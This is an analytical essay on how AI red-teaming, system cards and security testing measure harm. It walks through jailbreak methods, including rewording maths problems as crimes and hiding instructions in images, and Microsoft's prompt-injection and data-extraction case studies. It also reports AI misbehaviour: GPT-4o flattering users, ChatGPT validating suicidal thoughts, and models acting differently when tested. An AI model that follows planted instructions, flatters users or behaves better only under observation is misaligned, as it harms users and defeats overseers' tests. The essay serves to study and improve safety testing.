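Nikolić and colleagues tested eight types of jailbreak and measured the "jailbreak tax", the share of a model's accuracy lost when it answers through a jailbreak. The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. In one test, they reworded maths problems to involve crimes so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's safety training would make it refuse. Some attacks got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. The researchers found no clear relation between how often an attack succeeded and how useful the answers were. Ranking jailbreaks by success rate could therefore put one that yields nonsense above one that yields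 correct instructions.

They also found that the tax was about as large for larger models as for smaller ones, which suggested that it might offer some lasting protection. Newer evidence from *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests otherwise. The paper tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. One automated attack reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%, and it evaded Anthropic's classifiers on 92% to 100% of a set of harmful biology prompts.

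The two studies used different models and attacks. Zhu and colleagues also took the best of ten ways of asking for each jailbreak, which lowers the measured tax and is closer to what a determined attacker would do. All four researchers work at Anthropic, and their result is more believable because it is unwelcome for a company that sells these models. They advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a capable model much worse. Long tasks may be an exception, since a preliminary experiment with an agent found an average loss of 40%.

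The jailbreak tax, the drop in a model's accuracy after a jailbreak, matters only where the harm depends on a correct answer. An error in instructions for making a weapon may protect the public, but a chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm does damage even if its facts are all wrong.

A correct answer may also add nothing to what an attacker already has. In another dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic examined outputs that a researcher had presented as a jailbreak. It said that some hadn't come from the model and that the rest contained only public information, SecurityWeek reported. Anthropic's July 2026 draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak that scores zero on the first measure is rated "Informational",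 even if it works reliably.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw just before then would have scored highly, but the same jailbreak with the same output would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

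## What red-team reports and system cards record

Outsiders depend on the reports a company chooses to publish to learn what its own testers look for. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* is one of the most detailed. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had completed more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. The team worked mainly on application security in 2021 and has since increasingly tested for harmful content.

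### Microsoft's case studies

The team describes each finding under five headings: system, actor, technique, weakness and impact. The system is the model or product under test, and the actor is the person the testers imitate. For example, the system might be an assistant that summarises a worker's email. A scammer (the actor) sends the worker a message with hidden instructions for the assistant to output a malicious link (the technique). The attack works because the model can't reliably distinguish its instructions from the material it reads (the weakness). If the worker clicks the link, she may lose data or install malware (the impact).

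Unlike a conventional threat model, the scheme allows for an actor who means no harm. Microsoft's testers argue that it is "probably worse" for a model to give harmful content to someone who comes across it by accident than to someone who jailbreaks the model to get it. They add that most AI safety research nevertheless assumes an adversary. Three of their five case studies show how the scheme records very different problems.

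| | Outdated video component | Chatbot and a distressed user | Bias in generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | An attacker | Someone who is grieving, depressed or thinking of self-harm | An average user |
| What the testers did | Scanned the app's services, then sent a malicious video file | Played the user in a variety of long conversations | Sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people's genders by hand |
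| Weakness | Server-side request forgery (CWE-918) | Improper safety training | Model bias |
| Impact | Access to internal resources and higher privileges | Possible harm to the user's mental health | Images that may reinforce stereotypes |
| Repair | Secure version installed, component isolated | None reported | None reported |

The video case would fit into any penetration test report. The app used an old version of FFmpeg, a free program for processing video. The testers sent the app a playlist, a file that lists the addresses of a video's pieces. A malicious playlist can direct the server to addresses inside the company's network, which an outsider couldn't reach directly. A public catalogue of software weaknesses lists this mistake as CWE-918, so an engineer who has never seen the app can look up what went wrong and how to prevent it.

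"Improper safety training" is much less informative, because it identifies where the problem is but not what to change. The case study also describes a method without giving a result. It omits the number of conversations, the share of bad replies and any example of one. At the time, Microsoft was still writing guidelines for such tests with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The draft guidelines include examples of acceptable and risky replies and sort possible harms by severity, which Microsoft's public ratings don't yet do for content.

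Microsoft's scheme allows for an innocent actor, but its terms for what that actor does still come from computer security. Where possible, Microsoft takes its labels from catalogues of attack methods kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. It files the distressed user's conversations under "defense evasion", although a grieving person who talks to a chatbot isn't evading anything.

In the image case, a single output could not have proved the flaw. The testers asked for people such as a secretary and a boss without specifying gender, so a picture of a male boss with a female secretary was a legitimate answer. Such a picture is evidence of bias only if the generator draws most bosses as men, so the testers repeated each prompt. With 50 images, the margin of error is up to 14 percentage points either way, which is small enough to detect a strong bias but not a slight one. Microsoft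 published four representative images from the experiment but not the counts.

Microsoft's testers say that when a prompt produces something harmful, they may not know how often it would do so again or why it did, and people may disagree about whether the result is harmful. By contrast, they describe traditional security flaws as usually reproducible, explainable and straightforward to rate. They overstate how straightforward rating is, since Microsoft and the National Vulnerability Database scored EchoLeak 1.8 points apart.

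The other two case studies concern jailbreaks. In one, a model that reads both text and images usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activity, but often complied when the testers put the instructions in an image. The case study describes how frequently this happened only as "usually" and "often", without figures. In the other, the testers jailbroke a model and connected it to speech software to make an automated scammer that could hold a conversation. Microsoft lists the impact as a user falling for a scam, with possible financial loss and identity theft, although the testers had built a demonstration and reported no victims. The impact heading therefore covers both what testers observed and what they think could follow.

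Microsoft describes its most elaborate attack only briefly. Testers used prompts in a language with little training data to find the names of a product's internal functions. They then planted hidden instructions that made the model write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract users' private data. A tester who looked only at the model's replies might have seen nothing forbidden until the last step.

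The team chose its examples to illustrate lessons, so they don't show how common each kind of finding was. The team only finds risks and leaves repairs to product groups, which may explain why just one of the five case studies mentions a repair. The report does describe repeated rounds of attack and repair for Phi-3, a family of small language models that Microsoft trained.

### The 2023 exercise at DEF CON

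In August 2023 the organisers of the Generative Red Team Challenge at DEF CON let the public attack eight language models, from companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the organisers' 2024 transparency report, 2,244 people took part. Each had 50 minutes and a choice of 21 tasks, and didn't know which company's model was replying. One task was to extract a credit card number that the model was supposed to keep secret. Others were to get the model to make an arithmetic mistake, state false information or produce biased content.

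Participants submitted conversations they thought had succeeded and explained why. Human graders then accepted or rejected each one. Out of 17,469 conversations, they accepted 2,702, or 15.5%.

This figure isn't a failure rate for the eight models, because the total includes conversations that people gave up on or never submitted, and participants could choose tasks that looked easy. It also combines findings that the two professions would record separately. Accepted submissions included both breaches of confidentiality, such as a model revealing a number it was told to keep secret, and ordinary errors, such as a model getting a sum wrong, even if someone had to talk it into the mistake.

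The contest ended with the graders' decision. It had no round in which the companies changed a model and the same people repeated their attacks, as a penetration tester would after a repair. The organisers of a 2024 sequel asked for written flaw reports instead.

### What the current system cards cover

Developers now publish system cards every few weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed eight days later. The card's chapter on safeguards applies threat modelling, a step borrowed from security, to biological and chemical weapons.

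A model's name doesn't always identify what the testers attacked. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. A test of the model without its safeguards may therefore describe a system that ordinary customers can't use.

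The table below covers the two developers' recent system cards and outside tests of the same models. Each entry names its model because a company may change its tests between releases.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Content-policy tests | Single requests and longer conversations, including child safety, mental health and elections (Opus 5.5) | Difficult conversations based on real use, with separate tests for under-18s, agents and images (GPT-6 Astra) |
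| Prompt-injection tests | Several sets, all with results similar to or better than the previous model's (Opus 5.5) | Automated direct and indirect attacks, plus a test by Gray Swan (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Outside testers | METR and the UK's AI Security Institute (Fable and Mythos 5.2) | Gray Swan (GPT-6 Astra); SecureBio, Sequitur Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Hours or attempts | Over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty; 200 attempts per scenario in a coding test (both Fable 5) | Results for different numbers of attempts (GPT-6 Astra) |
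| Unit of the result | Share of harmless replies; share of attacks that succeed | Share of safe replies; share of attacks that the model resists |
| Severity | No evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak (Opus 5.5) | "Critical" and "High" describe the model's capabilities (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Repairs and retests | New system prompt for child-safety problems (Fable 5) | Old jailbreaks tried again (GPT-6 Astra); SecureBio retested a repaired version (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

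System cards now cover a wider range of topics than they once did. The chapters that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) range from biological threats and prompt injection to escapes from test environments and the welfare of the model itself. Much of this is the work of the third group of testers, who measure dangerous capabilities and misalignment, rather than of security or trust-and-safety testers.

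That group measures results in its own units. Anthropic asked people to use Mythos 5.2 to work on two scientific problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In the virus scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These figures are less reliable than a count of successful attacks, because the time saved is an estimate and the participants were judging themselves. But they measure how much a model helps, which jailbreak tests usually leave out.

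OpenAI's equivalent tests include Bio-Probe, in which a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), the company collected 21 results from seven academics who had not yet shared them publicly, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The set is small, and OpenAI calls the test exploratory.

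### What the content scores measure

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how a trust-and-safety team builds a test. The main content score is the "safe completion rate", the share of test cases in which the model's reply and actions stay within OpenAI's safety policies. The test conversations resemble difficult ones from real use, and OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic, so a score of 90% wouldn't mean that one in ten ChatGPT conversations violates the policies.

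The warning is fair, but it means that readers can't use the scores to estimate a harm's prevalence, such as how many teenagers got a harmful reply last week. Prevalence is one of the main things a trust-and-safety team needs to know to rank a harm. Hard questions are still a good way to check whether a new model has improved on an old one.

Some of OpenAI's tests on self-harm and violence resemble real conversations more than a list of forbidden questions could. Typically, the user's intent and the danger become clear only from the whole exchange. A security tester would struggle to report such a case as a vulnerability, because no single message is the attack and no boundary is crossed. OpenAI also ran these prompts with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations.

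OpenAI ran its main content tests without system-level safeguards, to check the model's own behaviour, but ran the tests for users under 18 with the protections for that age group switched on. The document's scores for adults and teenagers therefore come from different configurations. The under-18 tests cover six areas, including eating disorders and emotional reliance on the chatbot, and Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six.

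Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's performance on standard content and wellbeing tests as broadly comparable to that of Opus 5, but this overall comparison hides differences between topics. Opus 5.5 gave harmless replies to single requests slightly less often, mainly because of questions about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations, so a company worried about bioterrorism and one worried about stalkers would draw opposite conclusions about whether the model had become safer.

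Anthropic also tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, again without the additional safeguards it uses in production. The model helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it refused malicious requests least often. The two results probably have a common cause, because many security requests look the same whether they come from a defender or a criminal. Reporting only one of these rates would have made the model look simply less safe or simply better, depending on which was chosen.

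### Attacks, severity and repairs

OpenAI reports two kinds of jailbreak test for GPT-6 Astra. The simpler one uses a fixed set of hostile prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. OpenAI generated the prompts with attacker models, and half of the prompts came from an attacker it had not used to produce training data. This is a sensible precaution because a model trained against one attacker may have learned to resist little beyond that attacker's methods.

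In the other test, the attacker reads the model's replies and changes tactics over several turns. OpenAI limits the number of attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is the closest the card comes to a security tester's definition of success, because a single successful attack fails the model. OpenAI still reports the outcome as a rate, which it plots against the limit on attempts.

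The share of indirect prompt injection attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the share that succeeded fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. OpenAI ran these tests with GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and also used the GPT-Red approach to train the model. The improvement is probably real, but the score may partly reflect training against the same kind of attacker. The separate test by Gray Swan is therefore more valuable than another internal test would be.

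Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards use "critical" to mean different things. Anthropic uses it for the severity of a jailbreak, and has found no evidence of a critical-severity one in Opus 5.5, which doesn't rule out less severe ones. OpenAI uses it for a model's abilities. GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In CVSS, "critical" describes a flaw in software, so a model could be Critical in OpenAI's sense without anyone having found a critical flaw in it.

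OpenAI grades some misbehaviour by severity. In a simulation that used more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for "higher-severity" misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Few content tests count results by severity, but this count covers what the model did on its own rather than what a user extracted from it.

The time testers spent is harder to find. FoxxeLabs' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, First Public Mythos Model* reports that testers in an outside bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. Total hours help readers judge how hard testers tried, but they don't show how skilled the testers were or how many methods they used.

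The clearest record of a repair comes from an outside tester. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation gives the dates of each step:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | OpenAI gives SecureBio access |
| 30 October | SecureBio delivers preliminary findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI provides updated versions |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
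| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |

SecureBio tested several configurations of the same model. One had no biological safeguards, another had its separate classifiers switched off, and others had the full protections. With only the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening, while the fully protected configurations refused throughout. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request in the test.

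This sequence of finding, repair and retest closely resembles a penetration test. But customers could not have exploited the original flaw with these requests, because the classifiers were still in place to block them. Testing each layer separately showed that the product had been relying on only one. The perfect score after the repair is weaker evidence, because it comes from the same test that exposed the problem, and differently worded requests might still succeed.

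The GPT-6.2 card also reports a setback in jailbreak resistance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as having adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after seeing these regressions. Mowshowitz credits the company for reporting this plainly but considers the problem only partly mitigated. Unlike fixing a bug in code, moving a boundary may make the model refuse more legitimate requests. Anthropic made a similar trade with Opus 5.5, temporarily widening the safety margin of its classifiers while it worked on reducing false alarms.

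Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes child-safety problems that the company largely handled by updating the system prompt. This fix is quick and needs no retraining, but it protects only the products that use the new prompt. A developer who builds an app on the same model with different instructions may not benefit.

OpenAI uses regression testing, a routine from software engineering, for known jailbreaks. It tries attacks that worked in earlier testing periods on each new model to check that old weaknesses haven't returned. Confirming that an old attack fails is the closest a model's developer can come to marking a vulnerability as fixed.

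### Missing results

A result missing from a system card may mean that nobody ran the test, or that somebody ran it and the company withheld the result. OpenAI's cards, for example, no longer include two older sets of prompt-injection tests, one on connected services and one on search and function calls, which the company retired because recent models had come close to the maximum score. Retiring them makes sense if the scores no longer distinguish one model from another, but a weakness that returned in a later model might go unnoticed unless the newer tests also check for it.

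In OpenAI's private biology bounties, by contrast, people certainly tested the safeguards, but their confidentiality agreements bar them from disclosing either successes or failures.

A system card published on launch day can't include what OpenAI learns after release, when it monitors its content categories to see how the model performs in real use. Details of outside tests may also appear later and elsewhere. SecureBio published its account on 2 December, fifteen days after the release, and put the full methods and results in a separate technical report.

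A system card also does not show whether a company has tested its ordinary software. The outdated FFmpeg component that Microsoft's team found was part of a product, and a card for the underlying model would have had no obvious place to report it. Readers of a model's card might not be able to tell whether the developer had paid for penetration tests of every server behind its chatbot or of none.

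Cards also change after publication. Within four weeks of releasing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI corrected the scores of a health test it had run with the wrong configuration, removed a comparison chart and added appendices on further models. It also added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Anthropic corrected the Fable 5 card two days after publishing it. Checking a card's change log before quoting a figure helps avoid citing one that has since been corrected.

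Some missing results may be impossible to obtain with present methods, because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz goes further than that finding and argues that people should assume future versions always know. Even partial awareness is a problem, because a model that behaves better under test will have a lower failure rate on the system card than in use. Penetration testers rarely face this difficulty with ordinary software such as a web server, which doesn't check whether a request comes from a tester or an attacker.

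### Why the rates can't be ranked

The attack success rates reported for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5 don't show which is harder to hijack, because they come from different attackers, tasks and graders, and the companies may have had different safeguards switched on. OpenAI's 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra means that 0.21% of indirect attacks succeeded. For Fable 5, Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites a success rate of 0.41% for prompt injections against a coding agent, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, in a test with 200 attempts per scenario. GPT-6 Astra's rate is about half of Fable 5's, but either model could prove safer if both faced the same attacks.

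The 0.41% could be the share of scenarios in which any of 200 attempts worked, in which case an attacker with 200 tries would almost always fail. It could also be the success rate of each attempt, in which case the same attacker would have about a 56% chance of hijacking the agent at least once, assuming the attempts were independent.

Comparisons between models from one company are more reliable, but they can still mislead if the company built the test from an older model's failures. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of all possible prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the prompts that defeated the older model, the older model will resist 0% of them and the newer model 90%, even though the two are equally robust.

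OpenAI acknowledges this effect in its fixed jailbreak test. It designed the prompts to defeat earlier models, and it describes the lower scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as expected. The same caution may apply to OpenAI's figures for Astra's cyber safeguards. On its set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The size of that gap depends partly on how OpenAI chose the prompts, though Astra may well be much harder to jailbreak. OpenAI also advises against comparing its latest scores with those in previous cards, because its policies, graders and data change over time.

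Google's 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro reports content safety mainly as the change in percentage points from Google's previous model. A ten-point fall in the failure rate could be from 12% to 2% or from 60% to 50%, and only the first would put a model near the failure rates that other companies report.

A test that one outside group runs on every company's models avoids most of these problems, as Gray Swan's public competition did with 13 models, but it still measures resistance only to that group's attacks. The security firm PromptArmor runs a benchmark that simulates office work and checks whether an attacker could steal data or plant ransomware. In *FrontierBreach*, the firm writes that this is the only benchmark it knows of to have recorded successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial reason to advertise this, but if it is right, a buyer who looked at any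 of the other benchmarks would have seen an attack success rate of zero for a model that attackers can hijack.

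## What security testing overlooks

The security definition of a vulnerability leaves out harm that a product causes while it works normally and nobody breaks in. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A security finding needs an attacker, a crossed boundary and a demonstration that someone else can repeat.
2. Some serious harms lack at least one of these.
3. A team that records only security findings will therefore not record those harms.

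The conclusion follows from the premises, so critics can dispute only the premises or how many teams work this way. The three requirements describe bounty rules better than they describe how testers behave. A penetration tester who saw a chatbot mock a grieving user would probably tell somebody, and a mixed team such as Microsoft's would document it.

The claim that serious harms lack these features is easier to check, because several well-documented cases do. They lack different things.

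| Harm | Attacker | Crossed boundary | Repeatable demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT update that flattered users (2025) | None | None | Possible, as a rate across many replies |
| Safeguards that weaken in long conversations | None | None | Difficult, because each reply depends on what came before |
| Sexualised edits of strangers' photos with Grok (early 2026) | The user who asks for the edit | None that the software enforced | Easy |
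| Unequal treatment of groups | None | None | Impossible from a single case |

A security manager could accept all this and still defend the narrow definition. It lets staff check an outsider's report quickly, pass it to an engineer and confirm the fix, while other teams handle other harms. In each case, this defence depends on whether another team was responsible for those harms and whether the people who approved the release listened to that team.

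### An update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger people's mental health.

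OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their replies and making high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes favour replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes this change and several others, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately, together weakened the main score that had limited flattery. If a rival had flooded ChatGPT with fake approvals to produce the same behaviour, a security team could have called it data poisoning, but these approvals came from real customers and nobody had tampered with the model.

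The update went through four kinds of check before its release.

| Check | What it measured | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
| Hands-on checks by experts | How the model felt in use | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
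| A/B test, comparing the new version with the old | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a release, and the company describes them as "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". So safety testing had adopted security testing's assumption of an attacker. OpenAI also had tests for false statements and deception, which don't require a malicious user, but it used them mainly to track progress.

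The A/B test was badly suited to detecting flattery because it measured whether people liked the model, and people often like being flattered. It may also have been too small to reveal rare harm. In a hypothetical test with 10,000 people, about 15 a week would have shown explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, based on OpenAI's later estimate of 0.15%. Even if the model had treated all 15 badly, the average rating would hardly have changed.

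OpenAI staff had discussed sycophancy for some time, but the company did not explicitly ask its expert testers to look for it, and some testers were more concerned about the model's changed tone and style. OpenAI then had to decide whether a few subjective impressions justified holding back an update that had scored well. It released the update and later said this was the wrong decision. Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake of the launch was that OpenAI trusted automated evaluations and A/B tests over its experts.

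That criticism is fair, though easier to make in hindsight. "Slightly off" doesn't identify a behaviour or say how serious it is, and people who test many models probably feel something similar about several that turn out to be fine. A security tester's habits would have helped. Someone could have sent the same reckless business plan to the old and new versions a hundred times each and counted how often each praised it. Requiring a repeatable demonstration keeps some harms out of security reports, but in this case it might have produced evidence that managers found harder to set aside than an impression.

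By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. This weakens the argument that only security flaws have clear fixes, although a company can use this fix only if it still has an earlier version that behaves better.

Another team partly owned the problem. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance and on models that mirror their users, but their work had not become part of the release process, which had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI promised to add one. It also committed to blocking releases over problems with personality, reliability, deception or false statements, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test results look good.

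OpenAI also planned to add an optional early test with volunteers. This might not have caught the sycophancy in the April update, since volunteers can enjoy flattery too. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

### Harm that builds up over long conversations

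Some failures appear only after a person has talked to a chatbot for hours or weeks. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it gives an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

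A user may not be trying to get around any safeguard. In another of OpenAI's examples, someone who hasn't slept for two nights enthusiastically tells ChatGPT that he is invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might treat this as play and reinforce the idea by exploring it with him. A filter that looks for dangerous requests would have nothing to block, because he hasn't asked for anything forbidden.

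Long conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards never weakened. Suppose each reply has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, independently of the others. Over 300 replies, the chance of at least one harmful reply is:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

The same arithmetic applies to an attacker who keeps trying, but here a distressed user makes the attempts unintentionally. If the failure rate also rises as the conversation gets longer, the chance of at least one failure is higher.

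A security team would have trouble reproducing a failure that depends on a long conversation. A case handler might paste the last message into a new chat, get a safe reply such as a hotline number, and close the report. That is sensible practice for a login page, whose behavior doesn't depend on what a customer typed months earlier. To repeat the failure in a chatbot, the handler might need the whole conversation, anything the model had stored about the user, and the same version of the model. A company can instead simulate many long conversations and count the failures, but this produces a failure rate rather than a proof of concept.

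Scores depend heavily on the choice of test. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives results for several models on two sets of prompts. The newer set resembles real use more closely and consists largely of conversations with many turns. The figures below are the shares of replies on self-harm that avoided forbidden content.

| Test | GPT-4o | o4-mini | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
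| Standard set, intent and instructions together | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Newer set, intent | 84.9% | 86.2% | 95.0% |
| Newer set, instructions | 73.5% | 90.1% | 91.0% |

OpenAI made the newer set harder as well as longer, so length alone may not explain why GPT-4o's score fell from 100% to 73.5%. But the models scored almost the same on the standard set, while GPT-4o scored more than 16 points below the others on the newer set's requests for instructions. Someone who saw only GPT-4o's perfect score on the standard set would have had no reason to look further.

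Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who died by suicide that April. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over several months and helped him plan his death. It also alleges that OpenAI tested GPT-4o's safety almost entirely with isolated prompts, although it had designed the model for long conversations. The Raines infer this from the system card for GPT-5, a later model, and OpenAI may have run longer tests that it never published.

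OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Its court filing said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said the original complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that needed more context.

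The two accounts of the chats could both be true. The chats could include a hundred appropriate replies as well as harmful ones, and a selection of harmful replies can't show how common they were. A trust-and-safety tester who measured only the share of replies that mentioned a helpline might have given the whole history a good score.

In the filing, OpenAI also attributed the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, and noted that its terms prohibit asking for advice about self-harm, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. This is a legal defence and may not reflect what OpenAI's engineers believe. But if testers adopted the same view, they would be treating a suicidal teenager as the attacker in their threat model. It would also be hard for them to call such conversations unforeseeable, because OpenAI says it has trained its models since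 early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and steer people towards help.

OpenAI had people responsible for this kind of harm, so a security tester could reasonably have said the problem belonged to someone else. By August 2025 the company was working with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries. Whether safety staff were heard before GPT-4o's launch in May 2024 is in dispute. The Raines allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch ahead of Google, and that chief executive Sam Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming.

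OpenAI has since changed the model and the tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%. In February 2026, 21 months after GPT-4o's launch, *An update on our mental health-related work* announced new evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

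OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a further step, safety summaries. These are short notes on earlier warning signs, which the model can use in a later conversation if there is a serious safety concern. With the summaries and other changes, OpenAI reports a 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it doesn't give the starting rate. If the share of safe replies rose by half, at most two-thirds were safe before, because the new share can't exceed 100%. If OpenAI means it halved the unsafe replies, the earlier share could have been anything. The test cases were deliberately difficult.

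The lawsuits may reveal more about the testing than OpenAI's publications do, if internal records become evidence. A California court coordinated twelve cases against the company in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law filed three more in October, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families were still in court that December.

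### Grok and photographs of strangers

People can also cause harm deliberately without crossing a security boundary. Grok, xAI's chatbot, is built into the social network X. Users could type a prompt under any photo on X, and Grok would produce a realistic altered version, according to JURIST's *EU launches probe into sexual deepfakes on X*. Around the start of 2026, people used it to undress strangers in photos. There were also reports of sexualised images of children.

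Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Probed by UK Over Grok's Thousands of Sexualized Images* (2026) put the number of images in the thousands. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 tweets that mentioned Grok between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the material, and 81% of those people appeared to be women, Computer Weekly reported. These figures suggest that such images made up a large part of what people asked Grok for that week, but they don't show how many people were victims, since some users may have asked for swimwear pictures of themselves.

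A security tester would have found nothing broken. The user had permission to use the editor, the photo was already visible on X, and the editor returned what the user had requested. The person in the photo had not consented, but if the software had no rule about consent, there was no security boundary to test. Yet demonstrating the problem would have taken only one photo and one sentence.

Google's category of abuse risk fits the case better, but a quota, the usual remedy for abuse risks, would not be enough because even a single sexualised image of a real child is a grave harm.

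X could block requests to undress people, or let only the person who posted a photo edit it, so the argument that security reports stay narrow because narrow problems are fixable also does little to justify leaving this problem out. The second option would create a boundary that penetration testers routinely check, and a way around it would be an ordinary vulnerability. Someone could still save a photo and post it from his own account, so X would need to block the requests as well. The designers had not included this boundary, but a tester with a wider brief could have recommended it.

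X's first responses focused on users. It declined to comment on the British investigation but said that it removes illegal content and suspends accounts, according to Bloomberg Law. X also used its safety account to warn that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). These measures are the older, reactive form of trust and safety, and unless the company also changes the editor, another user can type the same prompt.

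Regulators opened investigations within weeks. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, is examining whether X took appropriate steps to protect people from illegal content. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. Before Ofcom can conclude that X broke the law, it has to issue a provisional decision and consider the company's reply. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the Grok investigation in October, nine months after it began.

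The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that the Commission will examine whether X properly assessed and mitigated the risks of deploying Grok's functions in the EU. X had moderators whose work covered harmful images. It is not publicly known whether the testing had a gap because none of them tried the editor on a stranger's photo before release, or whether someone did and the company launched it despite the result.

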